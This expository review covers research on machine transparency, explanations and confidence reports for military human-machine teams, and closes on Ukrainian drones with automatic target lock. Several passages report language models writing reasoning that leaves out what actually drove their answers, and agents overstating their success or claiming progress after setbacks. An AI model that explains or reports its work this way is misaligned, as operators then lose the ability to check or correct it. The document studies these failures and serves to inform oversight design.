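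Students also reported more trust in the agent's recommendations with the fullest display than with the simplest, possibly because the agent revealed its limits. They accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones, which is better evidence of calibration than the rise in reported trust. That rise does not show better calibration by itself, because the agent was equally accurate with all three displays.

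The result depends on why the agent made mistakes. Its plans were wrong because it lacked information that the students had, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions, but its explanations were always accurate. A student could read that the agent had picked a vehicle for its speed, remember that the commander cared more about something else, and choose the other plan. The experiment did not test what happens when the explanations are wrong.

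*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment, again with students, who used uncrewed vehicles to defend a base. It compared a display of basic information with one that added reasons and one that added reasons and uncertainties. With the fuller displays, students performed better and calibrated their trust better. They did not report a significantly higher workload, but they took longer to decide. A few extra seconds matter little when planning a patrol, but a Patriot crew may have only ten seconds in total.

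The 2018 review describes the three displays differently, with reasons included in even the simplest, forecasts of results added in the second, and uncertainty added in the third. Students may have improved because they saw the agent's reasons if Stowers and colleagues' own description is right, but if the review is right, every student saw the reasons and the improvement came from the forecasts.

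The experiment is also less informative about the two rates than Mercado's. According to Bhaskara, an early report found that correct acceptances were highest with the fullest display but gave no statistics to show whether the difference was more than chance. Students in that report rated the same display the least usable. It included a warning that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent had assumed the missing man would be found quickly. An operator who knows the terrain can judge that assumption, but only after stopping to read the message.

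### The Autonomous Squad Member

The laboratory also studied the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Its screen used small icons to show soldiers at a glance what the robot was doing, why it chose that action, and how much time or power it predicted the action would use.

The early results were weak. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that trust rose in one of three groups and found no effect on people's awareness of the robot or on their workload.

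In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) had 60 people watch the robot while looking out for threats in a virtual environment. Each person used four displays. The first showed the robot's current state and plan, the second added its main reason, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty. Adding predictions helped people understand the robot's reasoning and foresee what would happen to it. They also trusted the robot most with this third display. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload was the same with all four displays.

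Part of the gain in awareness is unsurprising, because the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants about information that only some displays showed, such as the robot's expected outcomes. A better test would ask about events that no display had predicted. Participants had no recommendations to accept or reject, so the experiment can't show whether their higher trust would have led to better decisions.

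The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the last study in the series, in which participants watched simulated soldiers and the robot cross a training course. The soldiers always reacted correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood what was happening. It always explained its action, the reason for it and the expected outcome, and in some trials it also revealed the underlying logic.

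After seeing an error, people trusted the robot less and rated it as less reliable, no matter how much it explained. The ratings recovered slowly if it made no more errors. People who had seen an error also remained less sure of their own judgement of the robot for the rest of the experiment. The deeper explanation raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information.

This is a reasonable way to treat a machine that has just failed. An explanation of why the robot misread one situation does not make the robot less likely to misread the next, unless the explanation shows that the cause was unusual. If the robot mistook a shadow for a ditch, the squad should expect trouble whenever the sun is low, but if a stone had cracked its camera, a new camera would fix the problem.

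### Accepting wrong advice along with right

Critics of transparency object that explanations can lead people to accept a machine's advice without checking it, because people see that the advice comes with reasons and assume the reasons are good. If so, explanations would raise acceptance of wrong advice as well as right.

Julia Wright, who led the last robot study, had earlier found signs of this in experiments with a convoy. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of them wrong, while participants also watched for threats and answered messages. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw the reason and how old the report behind it was, such as one hour old.

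In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. The group that saw only the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than either of the others. Adding the age of the report cancelled the benefit, perhaps because it was hard to tell whether fog reported an hour earlier had cleared or thickened. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that the group that made the best decisions also trusted RoboLeader the least. A developer who chose between these displays by asking people how much they trusted the agent would have rejected the one that led to the best decisions.

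In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons helped little. People who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse when the agent gave reasons, while the others were largely unaffected.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tests the objection on more decisions. In it, 131 undergraduates chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the students also saw bar graphs of the aid's calculation.

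Unlike Mercado's explanations, these graphs contained the aid's mistakes. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the graph had no rain symbol, and if it had miscalculated the effect, the graph showed the wrong number. A student could find either mistake by comparing the graph with the map, and had up to 25 seconds to do so.

With the graphs, students accepted more of the right recommendations, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust. But they rejected no more of the wrong ones than before. Their overall accuracy improved, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid.

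Whether this counts as success depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In an invented example, an aid makes 75 right recommendations and 25 wrong ones. Without explanations, a crew rejects 15 of the right ones and accepts 10 of the wrong ones, making 25 mistakes. With explanations, it rejects only 9 right ones but still accepts 10 wrong ones, making 19 mistakes. This is a clear gain if the recommendations are supply routes, but if they are targets, the crew still strikes the wrong target 10 times.

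Earlier experiments on similar tasks gave mixed results. The 2024 paper cites a study in which fuller explanations made people less likely to reject wrong advice, as critics fear. In another, researchers told participants beforehand how reliable the aid would be. Explanations helped participants reject wrong advice only when they expected an unreliable aid, apparently because people examined an explanation closely only if they thought they might find a mistake.

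A user has little reason to read the explanations of an aid that is right 99% of the time, so she may have stopped reading them by the time it makes a mistake.

Evidence from other tasks does not settle the dispute. Rajabiyazdi, an engineer who wrote a University of Toronto thesis on the subject, pooled ten experiments and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The effect may vary too much between tasks for ten experiments to estimate it precisely. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), people answered questions with help from a virtual agent. Both their trust and their performance were related to how explainable they found the agent, but the statistical evidence was much stronger for trust.

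In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that operators who could choose how much explanation to see were no more accurate than those with a fixed display, even though offering a choice is an obvious remedy for differences between people.

### When an explanation is cheap to check

These results make more sense if an explanation is a way to make advice easier to check. A person can always check advice by solving the problem herself, but that takes time and wastes the machine's help. An explanation is useful if she can test it faster than she can solve the problem.

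In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked participants to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation was easy to check. When the maze was easy, people could check the AI's answer without help, so explanations made little difference.

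Students in Mercado's experiment could easily check the agent's reasons against a few messages they had already received. Checking the advice in the 2024 experiment took much more work than accepting it, because students had to search several graphs and a map for a symbol that was not there. Finding an error also did not prove the recommendation wrong, because the researchers had included some harmless errors in correct recommendations.

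The same principle applies to military displays. If an aid labels a vehicle a tank and outlines its barrel in the image, a gunner can check whether the outlined part is a barrel. But if a breaching robot reports that a lane is clear because its radar found no mines, the soldiers behind it have no quick way to check. More detail about the radar's processing would take longer to read without making the lane easier to inspect.

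The person also needs evidence that did not come from the machine. If a sensor is wrong and the machine's explanation repeats the error, the explanation will still match the display, because the display uses data from the same sensor.

Under time pressure, even a quick check can take too long. Most participants in these experiments were not under fire, and those in the 2024 study had no second task. Training might partly offset time pressure, because an expert can see at once that a reason is implausible. According to the 2024 paper, studies of experts in more realistic work, including nuclear plant control, have generally found that transparency improves performance. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on systems that steer ships away from collisions, also found that transparency affected awareness and performance, but not mental workload.

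### French fighter pilots and a route planner

Few of these experiments used the people who would take the advice in war. An exception is *Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, in which Donnot, Hauret and colleagues put operational French fighter pilots through a simulated combat mission with an AI system that planned routes. The researchers came from the French Air Warfare Center and Thales, which makes fighter electronics.

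They gave more weight to what pilots did than to what pilots said they felt. They looked for cases of both undertrust and overtrust, and tried to find what had caused each one. They used these cases to derive ergonomic design principles for the planner, which they consider relevant to other AI systems in the cockpit.

Studying the rejection of good advice and the acceptance of bad advice together has an advantage over asking how to raise trust, because the two errors can call for different explanations. Suppose one pilot rejects a good route because it bends away from the target for no visible reason. It would help her to see the radar that the route avoids. Another pilot accepts a bad route because it looks tidy on the map, although the planner has no information about a missile battery reported ten minutes ago. Explaining the route's merits more fully would make him more confident in it.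 He needs to see which reports the planner has used and which it has not.

### Explanations from language models

Route planners like these can often show the calculation that produced their advice. Suppose a planner chooses the route with the lowest cost, where

cost = minutes of travel + 60 × chance of being seen

A road takes 20 minutes with a 50% chance of being seen, so the planner gives it a score of 50. A forest track takes 35 minutes with a 10% chance, so it scores 41, and the planner picks the track because a lower score is better. An officer can see that the road lost because of its 50% risk. If she knows that the enemy patrol watching the road has left, she can change that figure to 10%. The road's score then falls to 26, and the planner switches to it.

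The planner's explanation can still mislead her about the world, because the 50% may be a bad estimate and the formula leaves out anything its designers forgot, such as civilians on the track. But the explanation is faithful, meaning the factors it lists are the ones that produced the choice.

A language model's explanation is not necessarily faithful in this sense. The model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, one piece of text at a time. It has learned from human writing what a good reason for a route looks like, but nothing in the process forces the reasons it gives to match the computation that led to its answer.

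*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports how often models' written reasoning mentioned a hint that had influenced their answers. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when the hint was present, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may be different for their successors.

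*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of its computation estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying, the method taught in school. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, so its explanation didn't describe the method it had used.

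An unfaithful explanation can still contain a good argument. Suppose a language model recommends a forest track and explains that it is hidden and short. If an officer confirms both, she has some reason to use the track, however the model arrived at its recommendation. The danger is that the explanation leaves out what decided the choice. The model may have picked the track because it came first in the list of options, or because its input included an outdated message recommending it. The officer could check the stated reasons and find them true without discovering this. She would also be wrong to assume that the model would change its advice if the track lost its cover.

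Before a system reaches a unit, testers can check whether its explanations match what drives its recommendations. They can change a factor that the explanation cites and see whether the recommendation changes, then do the same with a factor it does not mention. A crew has no time for this during a mission. A safer design might use a language model to turn an officer's request into settings for ordinary planning software, then display the software's figures beside the model's summary.

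People can miss an aid's mistakes even when a display faithfully shows how it works. In the 2024 experiment, the graphs showed the aid's real calculation, including its errors, but students accepted as many wrong recommendations as they had without the graphs.

### Explanations in both directions

The officer who corrected the planner's estimate was giving the planner information as well as getting information from it. Researchers call this two-way exchange bidirectional transparency. The 2018 review extends the three levels so that the person also shares goals, reasons and expectations with the machine. For example, if an agent shows that it has planned around three constraints, a commander who knows that one no longer applies can tell the agent to ignore it.

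Other proposals would have the machine monitor the person. In Joseph Lyons's model, which Bhaskara summarises, a robot detects when its operator is tired or overloaded and offers to take on more of the work. This would help only if the robot detected the operator's state correctly, and a tired operator is less likely to notice a mistake.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a team in which a person and an AI keep explaining their reasoning to each other, and the AI's authority changes with trust, shared awareness and uncertainty. They tested the idea in a computer simulation of an invented case. In it, a planner and an AI consider a cyberattack that would disable a coastal city's air defences for an hour but might also cut hospital connections, so they must weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians.

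The experiment was a simulation with no human participants. Equations represented the planner's expertise, trust and mental workload, and the researchers chose the starting values. In the first half-hour of simulated time, exchanging explanations made both sides more competent, and the AI gained authority. Trust then collapsed faster than the oversight rules could reduce the AI's authority, after which that authority was abruptly withdrawn.

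The equation for authority shows how much depends on the chosen numbers. With their weights, it changes at a rate of

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Trust starts at 0.40, awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, which gives a rate of 0.18, so the AI's authority rises. Even if uncertainty were 1, the rate would still be slightly above zero, so by this equation alone, uncertainty could not have reduced the AI's authority until trust or awareness had fallen. A different weight on uncertainty would have produced a more cautious AI, and only experiments with military planners could show which weights resemble those of real people.

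Maathuis and Cools cite one experiment in which people worked with a robot in a simulated urban search and rescue. Structured exercises in learning from each other improved people's understanding of the robot, but this did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

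## Experiments on machines that report their confidence

A soldier under fire may have no time to check a machine's reasoning, but she can read a number at a glance. Some engineers have therefore built machines that display a confidence report, the machine's own estimate of how likely it is to be right or to succeed. In experiments, these reports have helped pilots decide when to doubt an aid. They help only if the numbers are accurate, and those from current AI models are often far too high.

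### What makes a confidence report honest

A machine's confidence reports are calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. Since one in five of those answers should be wrong, a single error doesn't show that the reports are miscalibrated, and testers need many answers to judge them.

Suppose a target-recognition aid labels 100 identifications 90% and another 100 identifications 60%.

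| Stated confidence | Identifications | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points |
| 60% | 100 | 56 | 4 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers) × |stated confidence − share correct|

Here it is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4, or 12 points. With only the first group, it would be 20.

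*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measured gap between an aid's confidence and its accuracy depends on how testers group the answers. Suppose an aid gives 50 answers at 95% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 85%, all of them right. If testers group the answers by confidence level, each group has a gap of 15 percentage points. If they put all the answers in one group, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 90%, so the measured gap is zero.

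A report can also have no calibration error and still be useless. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a machine that attaches the same confidence to every answer, equal to its overall accuracy. The paper therefore treats discrimination separately from calibration. Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50%, the confidence is no better than a coin toss for deciding which answers to check.

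The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so a lower score is better. The 100 identifications labelled 90% score 0.25, the same as if the aid had labelled them all 50%. If the aid had labelled them all 70%, the share it got right, they would have scored 0.21.

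A machine's confidence can be calibrated when a person's trust in it is not, and vice versa. If an aid is right about 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, an operator who takes the report at face value trusts the aid too much. A colleague who has learned the actual rate has calibrated trust in the aid, even though its reports are wrong. An operator can also ignore an accurate display, as many of Okamura and Yamada's volunteers did when their drone flew into a storm.

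### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but they require nearly opposite recoveries, so a wrong diagnosis can make the stall worse. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other 15 saw its continually updated confidence and how that confidence had changed over time.

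The pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were better at judging the aid's accuracy. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working. The reversals are the best evidence about compliance with wrong advice, because a pilot who had acted on a wrong diagnosis could still avoid a stall by reversing that response.

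An invented case shows why a pilot needs to know more than an aid's overall reliability. The aid is right in 19 of 20 common icing encounters and 5 of 10 unusual ones, so its overall reliability is 80%. A pilot who would be right 70% of the time alone, and who knows only the overall figure, does best to follow the aid every time, and gets 24 of the 30 right. If the display shows her which encounters are unusual, she can use her own judgement in those ten and follow the aid otherwise, and she will get about 26 right.

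An earlier icing experiment by Sarter and colleagues found that accurate advice helped pilots, but inaccurate advice made them perform worse than having no aid. The harm was greatest when the display gave instructions instead of describing the aircraft's condition, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A drop in the aid's reported confidence is most useful in those cases, if one occurs.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss used a more military task. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, then an aid's confidence (25%, 50% or 75%) that the image contained an enemy target. These figures matched how often targets were present. When the images were clear, students reported a target in about 8 of 24 images at 25% confidence and 18 of 24 at 75%. False alarms also rose, from 26% of the images without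 a target to 63%. When the images were poor, students were more likely to go along with a fairly confident aid if the researchers had described it as an expert system.

The students' averages imply that they were right about 70% of the time when the aid was 75% confident and the images were clear. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the aid and reported a target, so by overall accuracy they followed it too little. But they would then have reported a target in every one of those images that was empty, which would be unacceptable if each report led to a strike. Even when a 75% confidence rating is accurate, a gunner still has to decide how certain she needs to be that there is a target before firing.

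People do not always respond to confidence figures. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes earlier findings as mixed and cites one study in which a percentage had little effect on reliance when people also saw the model's overall accuracy. The icing display may have worked better because instructor pilots had 28 approaches to learn what its changes meant and could feel the aircraft respond when the aid was wrong.

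### Warnings shown only when trust goes wrong

A pilot busy with other work may stop looking at a figure that is always on the screen. Okamura and Yamada therefore tested warnings that appeared only when a volunteer seemed to be trusting the drone too much. Of the 194 people who joined the online experiment, 78 flew the drone off course and ran out of time, which left 116 in five groups.

At each checkpoint, the software showed a warning if a volunteer chose the drone's automatic inspection when manual inspection was more accurate and had done the same at either of the previous two checkpoints. Four groups each got a different kind of warning, and a fifth got none.

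| Warning | Manual inspections in the storm |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Red warning triangle | 37% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 37% |
| Falling tone | 42% |
| Written message that the choice might not be a good idea | 63% |

All four groups with warnings switched to manual inspection significantly more often after the storm began than before, but only the written message produced a significantly higher rate of switching than no warning. Okamura and Yamada suggest the message worked best because it referred to the choice the volunteer was making. The tone may have been hard to hear over the simulated thunder, which is a reason to doubt that audible warnings would work well in a noisy cockpit.

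The group with the written message got 72% of its inspections right in the storm, compared with 60% for the group without warnings. The differences in accuracy among the five groups could have been due to chance, but a gap of this size is plausible because people were right about 86% of the time and the drone 50%. At those rates, raising manual inspections from 22% to 63% should raise accuracy from about 58% to 73%.

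The volunteers may have learned to distrust the drone in bad weather, or they may simply have obeyed the message. The experiment cannot show which, because the warnings appeared only when they were right. If some had appeared in fine weather, when the drone was more accurate, volunteers who obeyed them would have done worse.

The researchers had set the drone's reliability themselves, but in combat the software would have to estimate it.

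### A win estimate for dogfights

Engineers at SoarTech tried to make such an estimate for the pilots in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. The company led this part of the programme's first phase with support from Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021).

The team built its display in virtual reality and put it in the pilot's headset, where it stayed in view when she turned her head. Taylor describes three indicators, chosen after pilots said in interviews that they cared about safety, performance and the state of the fight.

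| Indicator | What the pilot saw | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Whether the aircraft was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and which way the fight was moving | The autonomy |
| Win estimate | "W30: 75", a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds | A separate assessor, using past performance in similar situations |
| Manoeuvre warning | The direction and force of a turn some seconds ahead, with a voice warning before hard turns | The autonomy's own predictions |

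Pilots found the situation indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The manoeuvre warning was not fully working when they tried it, and pilots in a simulator do not need to brace for hard turns. The win estimate was difficult to compute, and Taylor concluded that it would be useful only if it was reliable.

All three indicators depended on data from the autonomy software, and different companies' software did not produce equivalent data. A 75 from one company's software could therefore mislead a pilot who had learned what 75 meant with another's.

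The software also reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display enough for people to follow it, which creates a delay. Suppose the display shows an average of the last six seconds, and the software's chance of winning drops suddenly from 90% to 60%. The displayed figure will take four seconds to fall to 70%. A pilot who would take over below 70% will leave the software in control for those four seconds.

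Even a current and accurate figure is useful only when the pilot compares it with her own chances. Suppose she would win 70% of fights from the same position, and the display gives the machine a 75% chance. If the display is accurate, she should leave the machine in control, which would win her five more fights in every hundred. If the display overstates the chance by 15 points, the machine would win only 60%, and she should take over. By believing the display, she would lose ten more fights in every hundred than by flying herself. In Okamura and Yamada's terms, this is overtrust, because she believes the machine is more likely to win than she is when it is actually less likely.

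If she knows about the error, she can correct for it by leaving the machine in control only when the display shows more than 85%. More often she will only suspect it. If *x* is the probability that the display overstates by 15 points, and it is otherwise accurate, the machine's chance of winning is 75 − 15*x* percent, which falls below 70% when *x* is more than one in three. A pilot with more doubt than that should fly the aircraft herself, unless the rest of the battle needs her attention more.

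Her own 70% may be wrong too. A pilot who wins 70% of her practice fights will win less often when she takes over with an enemy already behind her. The display also doesn't show what makes up the other 25%. If it is mostly fights that neither side wins within 30 seconds, she has time to wait, but if it is mostly fights in which she is shot down, she may prefer to break off.

### How well current models state their confidence

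Language models can report their confidence in words or numbers, and developers are beginning to use them to control robots. On short questions, the confidence some of the better models report is about as accurate as a person's. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which could be answered only by someone who had been at a particular place on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

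The other models varied widely. Five of the 15 scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest models in the test, so users cannot assume that a newer model reports its confidence more accurately. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

The estimates are much worse when models predict whether they can complete a whole task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 programming tasks, although the Claude models appeared to be improving. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of completing tasks at a computer's command line. On the easier set of tasks, the best-calibrated model overstated its success by 13 points and the worst by 38.

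A model can remain overconfident even after it finishes a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one model, after completing its attempts, estimated its success rate at 77% when it was actually 22%. The results may differ from those on short questions because errors accumulate over many steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 97% of the time will get all 20 right only 54% of the time, even though each step looks safe.

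Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tried a much harder task. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open geometry conjectures that it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance for each. They removed 13 unsuitable conjectures. Its estimates for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, and it resolved nine of them (10.3%). Resolving nine open conjectures is a remarkable mathematical result, but the forecasts were very poor, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 51 points.

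Some of that gap may arise because the model picked the problems with the highest estimates, which tends to select those whose difficulty it had underestimated. But the other studies did not let models choose their tasks, and some found gaps almost as large or larger.

The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures. The model resolved 4 of the 17 it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A commander could use such numbers to decide which of a machine's reports to check first, without treating the numbers as accurate probabilities.

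### Robots that misjudge their own progress

A robot needs to keep its estimate up to date as it works. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight recent models, including versions of GPT-6.1, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8, could do this. Each model controlled a simulated body through 100 household tasks. Throughout each task, it reported what it had achieved and what its last action had changed, predicted how the task would end, and gave a confidence for each answer. In about half of the runs, the researchers caused something to go wrong, such as a held object falling to the floor.

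Late in the tasks, all eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 11 to 22 points on average. They were good at recognising progress but often missed setbacks. In one run, a model picked up a mop and correctly reported progress with 99% confidence. The mop then fell, and the model reported no change, again with 99% confidence. In another run, a piece of bread fell to the floor, and the model concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread. A drone that counted a target as destroyed because it no longer carried its missile would make the same kind of mistake.

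These errors also affected the forecasts. After wrongly reporting progress, models became more confident that they would finish. When they changed a forecast at the same time as making a false report, the forecast became less accurate. A soldier who saw the confidence rise would take it as a sign that the robot was doing well.

Yang and colleagues then corrected the confidence figures without changing the models. For each model and type of report, they fitted a curve that converts the stated confidence into the success rate the model had achieved at that level. This lowered the calibration error of all eight models for every type of report. For Gemini's reports on what had just changed, the error fell to 0.03 points. But Gemini's original figures had hardly differed between right and wrong reports, so the correction gave every one of these reports nearly the same confidence. An operator would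 learn how often Gemini was right but could not use the corrected figures to tell which reports were right.

Training may improve discrimination as well. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small language model for stating a confidence that matched how its tasks turned out. The model became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, and its success rate did not fall. However, it showed little sign of recognising which attempts at the same task would fail, and a pilot deciding whether to take over needs to know whether the current attempt is likely to fail.

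### Unfamiliar conditions and enemy deception

All of these corrections rely on past results, so they may fail when conditions change. In *Blind Spots*, the models' success rates fell more than their estimates did on the harder set of tasks, so their overconfidence grew by two or three points. Conditions could change much more in combat, where an enemy would choose the changes.

Image classifiers have a particular weakness here. Many compute a score for each category they know, then turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

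probability of a category = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all categories

Suppose a classifier can label an object only as a tank, truck or car, and gives a clear photograph of a tank the scores 6, 2 and 1. These scores convert to a probability of about 98% for "tank". An inflatable decoy might resemble all three much less and get the scores 3, −1 and −2. The probability of "tank" is again about 98%, because the conversion depends only on the differences between the scores. An operator shown only the percentage would not see the low scores, which might have been a sign that the object was unfamiliar.

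Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues write in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) that these probabilities are uncalibrated, vulnerable to deliberate attack and inadequate for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

An enemy can also make accurate confidence figures wrong without tampering with the software. Suppose that in testing, 90 of the 100 objects an aid labelled "tank, 90%" were tanks. The enemy then sets up one convincing decoy for each real tank. The aid will now give that label to 90 tanks, 90 decoys and 10 other objects. Only 47% of the labelled objects are tanks, but the display still shows 90%. Maathuis and Cools propose reducing an AI's authority as uncertainty rises, but this would not help if the system measured uncertainty by these figures, because the decoys do not change them.

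### Self-assessment or an outside assessor

A machine's self-assessment can use information that nobody else has, such as how closely two options scored or whether a sensor has just dropped out. It can also change within a fraction of a second. But the self-assessment may contain the same errors it is supposed to reveal, and so may a machine's explanation.

Warmsley and colleagues tested a partial solution, a separate network trained to predict when an image classifier would be wrong. Volunteers worked with two versions of the classifier, both 80% accurate, on sets of 50 images. One version flagged images for help based on its ordinary probabilities, and the other used the separate network. In the first round, eight volunteers reported about 34% more trust in the version with the separate network. Across the study, teams performed about 5% better with that version.

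People can place more trust in an equally accurate classifier without overtrusting it if it asks for help at the right moments, because it then makes fewer mistakes when it does not ask. If it is wrong on 10 of 50 images and asks for help with exactly those 10, people can safely trust its other 40 answers. The separate network still worked from the classifier's own view of each image, and the researchers had picked clear images of single objects, so the experiment does not show how the network would cope with camouflage.

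An assessor outside the machine can use its performance record, which is probably a better guide than the machine's own rating of its skill. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own skill were comparatively unreliable predictors of success. It also reports that performance varied greatly even between tasks that used the same data. A good record at recognising trucks is therefore weak evidence of skill at recognising launchers.

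The outside assessor's weakness is that it needs comparable cases. Suppose the autonomy estimates its chance of winning at 90%, but it has won only six of the ten recorded fights that began in a similar position. That is a 60% win rate, but with so few fights, the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. In a situation that nobody has recorded, the assessor has no basis for an estimate.

Taylor thought the win estimate would probably have to combine the machine's own assessment with a third party's. One way would be to show the lower of the two figures, which would protect the pilot from an overconfident machine but would sometimes lead her to take over from one that flies better than she does. When the two figures differ widely, or there are few similar fights on record, the display could show a range or no number. If the pilot sees no number, she knows she must rely on her own judgement,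 whereas a precise 75% would hide how little anyone knows about the fight.

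## Drone crews in Ukraine and automatic target lock

Ukrainian drone crews have learned to use automatic target lock in combat, whereas the people in these experiments mostly worked with simulated machines. The function lets a small attack drone finish its strike by itself after Russian jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Crews can come to trust it quickly because they fly many attacks, can often watch the result on video, and lose only a cheap drone when it fails. But a video of a hit doesn't show whether the crew chose the right target, and a good record can soon be out of date when the enemy adapts.

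Nearly all the evidence is anecdotal. It comes from journalists' interviews, a few crews' own counts and companies that sell drones. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of attacks with and without automatic target lock.

### How the lock works

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target, where it explodes. Its radio link often fails near the end of the flight, because hills and buildings block the signal close to the ground and Russian units run jammers around valuable equipment. Jajcay (2025) collected figures as a volunteer on a Ukrainian drone team and reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's sorties.

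CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by a Washington think tank, describes an attack with VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems:

1. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN code to enable the targeting function.
2. She flies the drone towards the target area by hand. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, she can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through.
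3. She looks for a target and confirms it by eye.
4. She locks on to a point, and the drone flies itself the rest of the way.
5. While the link lasts, she can still adjust the aim slightly, for example towards thinner armour.

In a similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. The module costs about $50 to $100. The Kyiv Independent compares this kind of tracking to the focus tracking on an ordinary camera.

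It is unclear how common the lock is. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (October 2025) called it "fairly standard" across the FPV fleet. But two months later, The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reported that drones under full human control were still far more abundant and caused most battlefield wounds. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 for small quadcopters and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

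### What the pilot still decides

The pilot chooses the target and decides whether and when to engage the lock. She can call off the attack only while her link to the drone lasts. The lock is most useful when jamming is about to cut that link, so she often cannot call off the attack after engaging the lock.

By summer 2025, the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had extended the range of its target lock from 400 metres to 2,000 metres. At 70 miles an hour, a drone covers 400 metres in 13 seconds and 2,000 metres in just over a minute, which is long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. The longer range gets the drone past more jammers, but crews need more trust that nothing will change before it hits.

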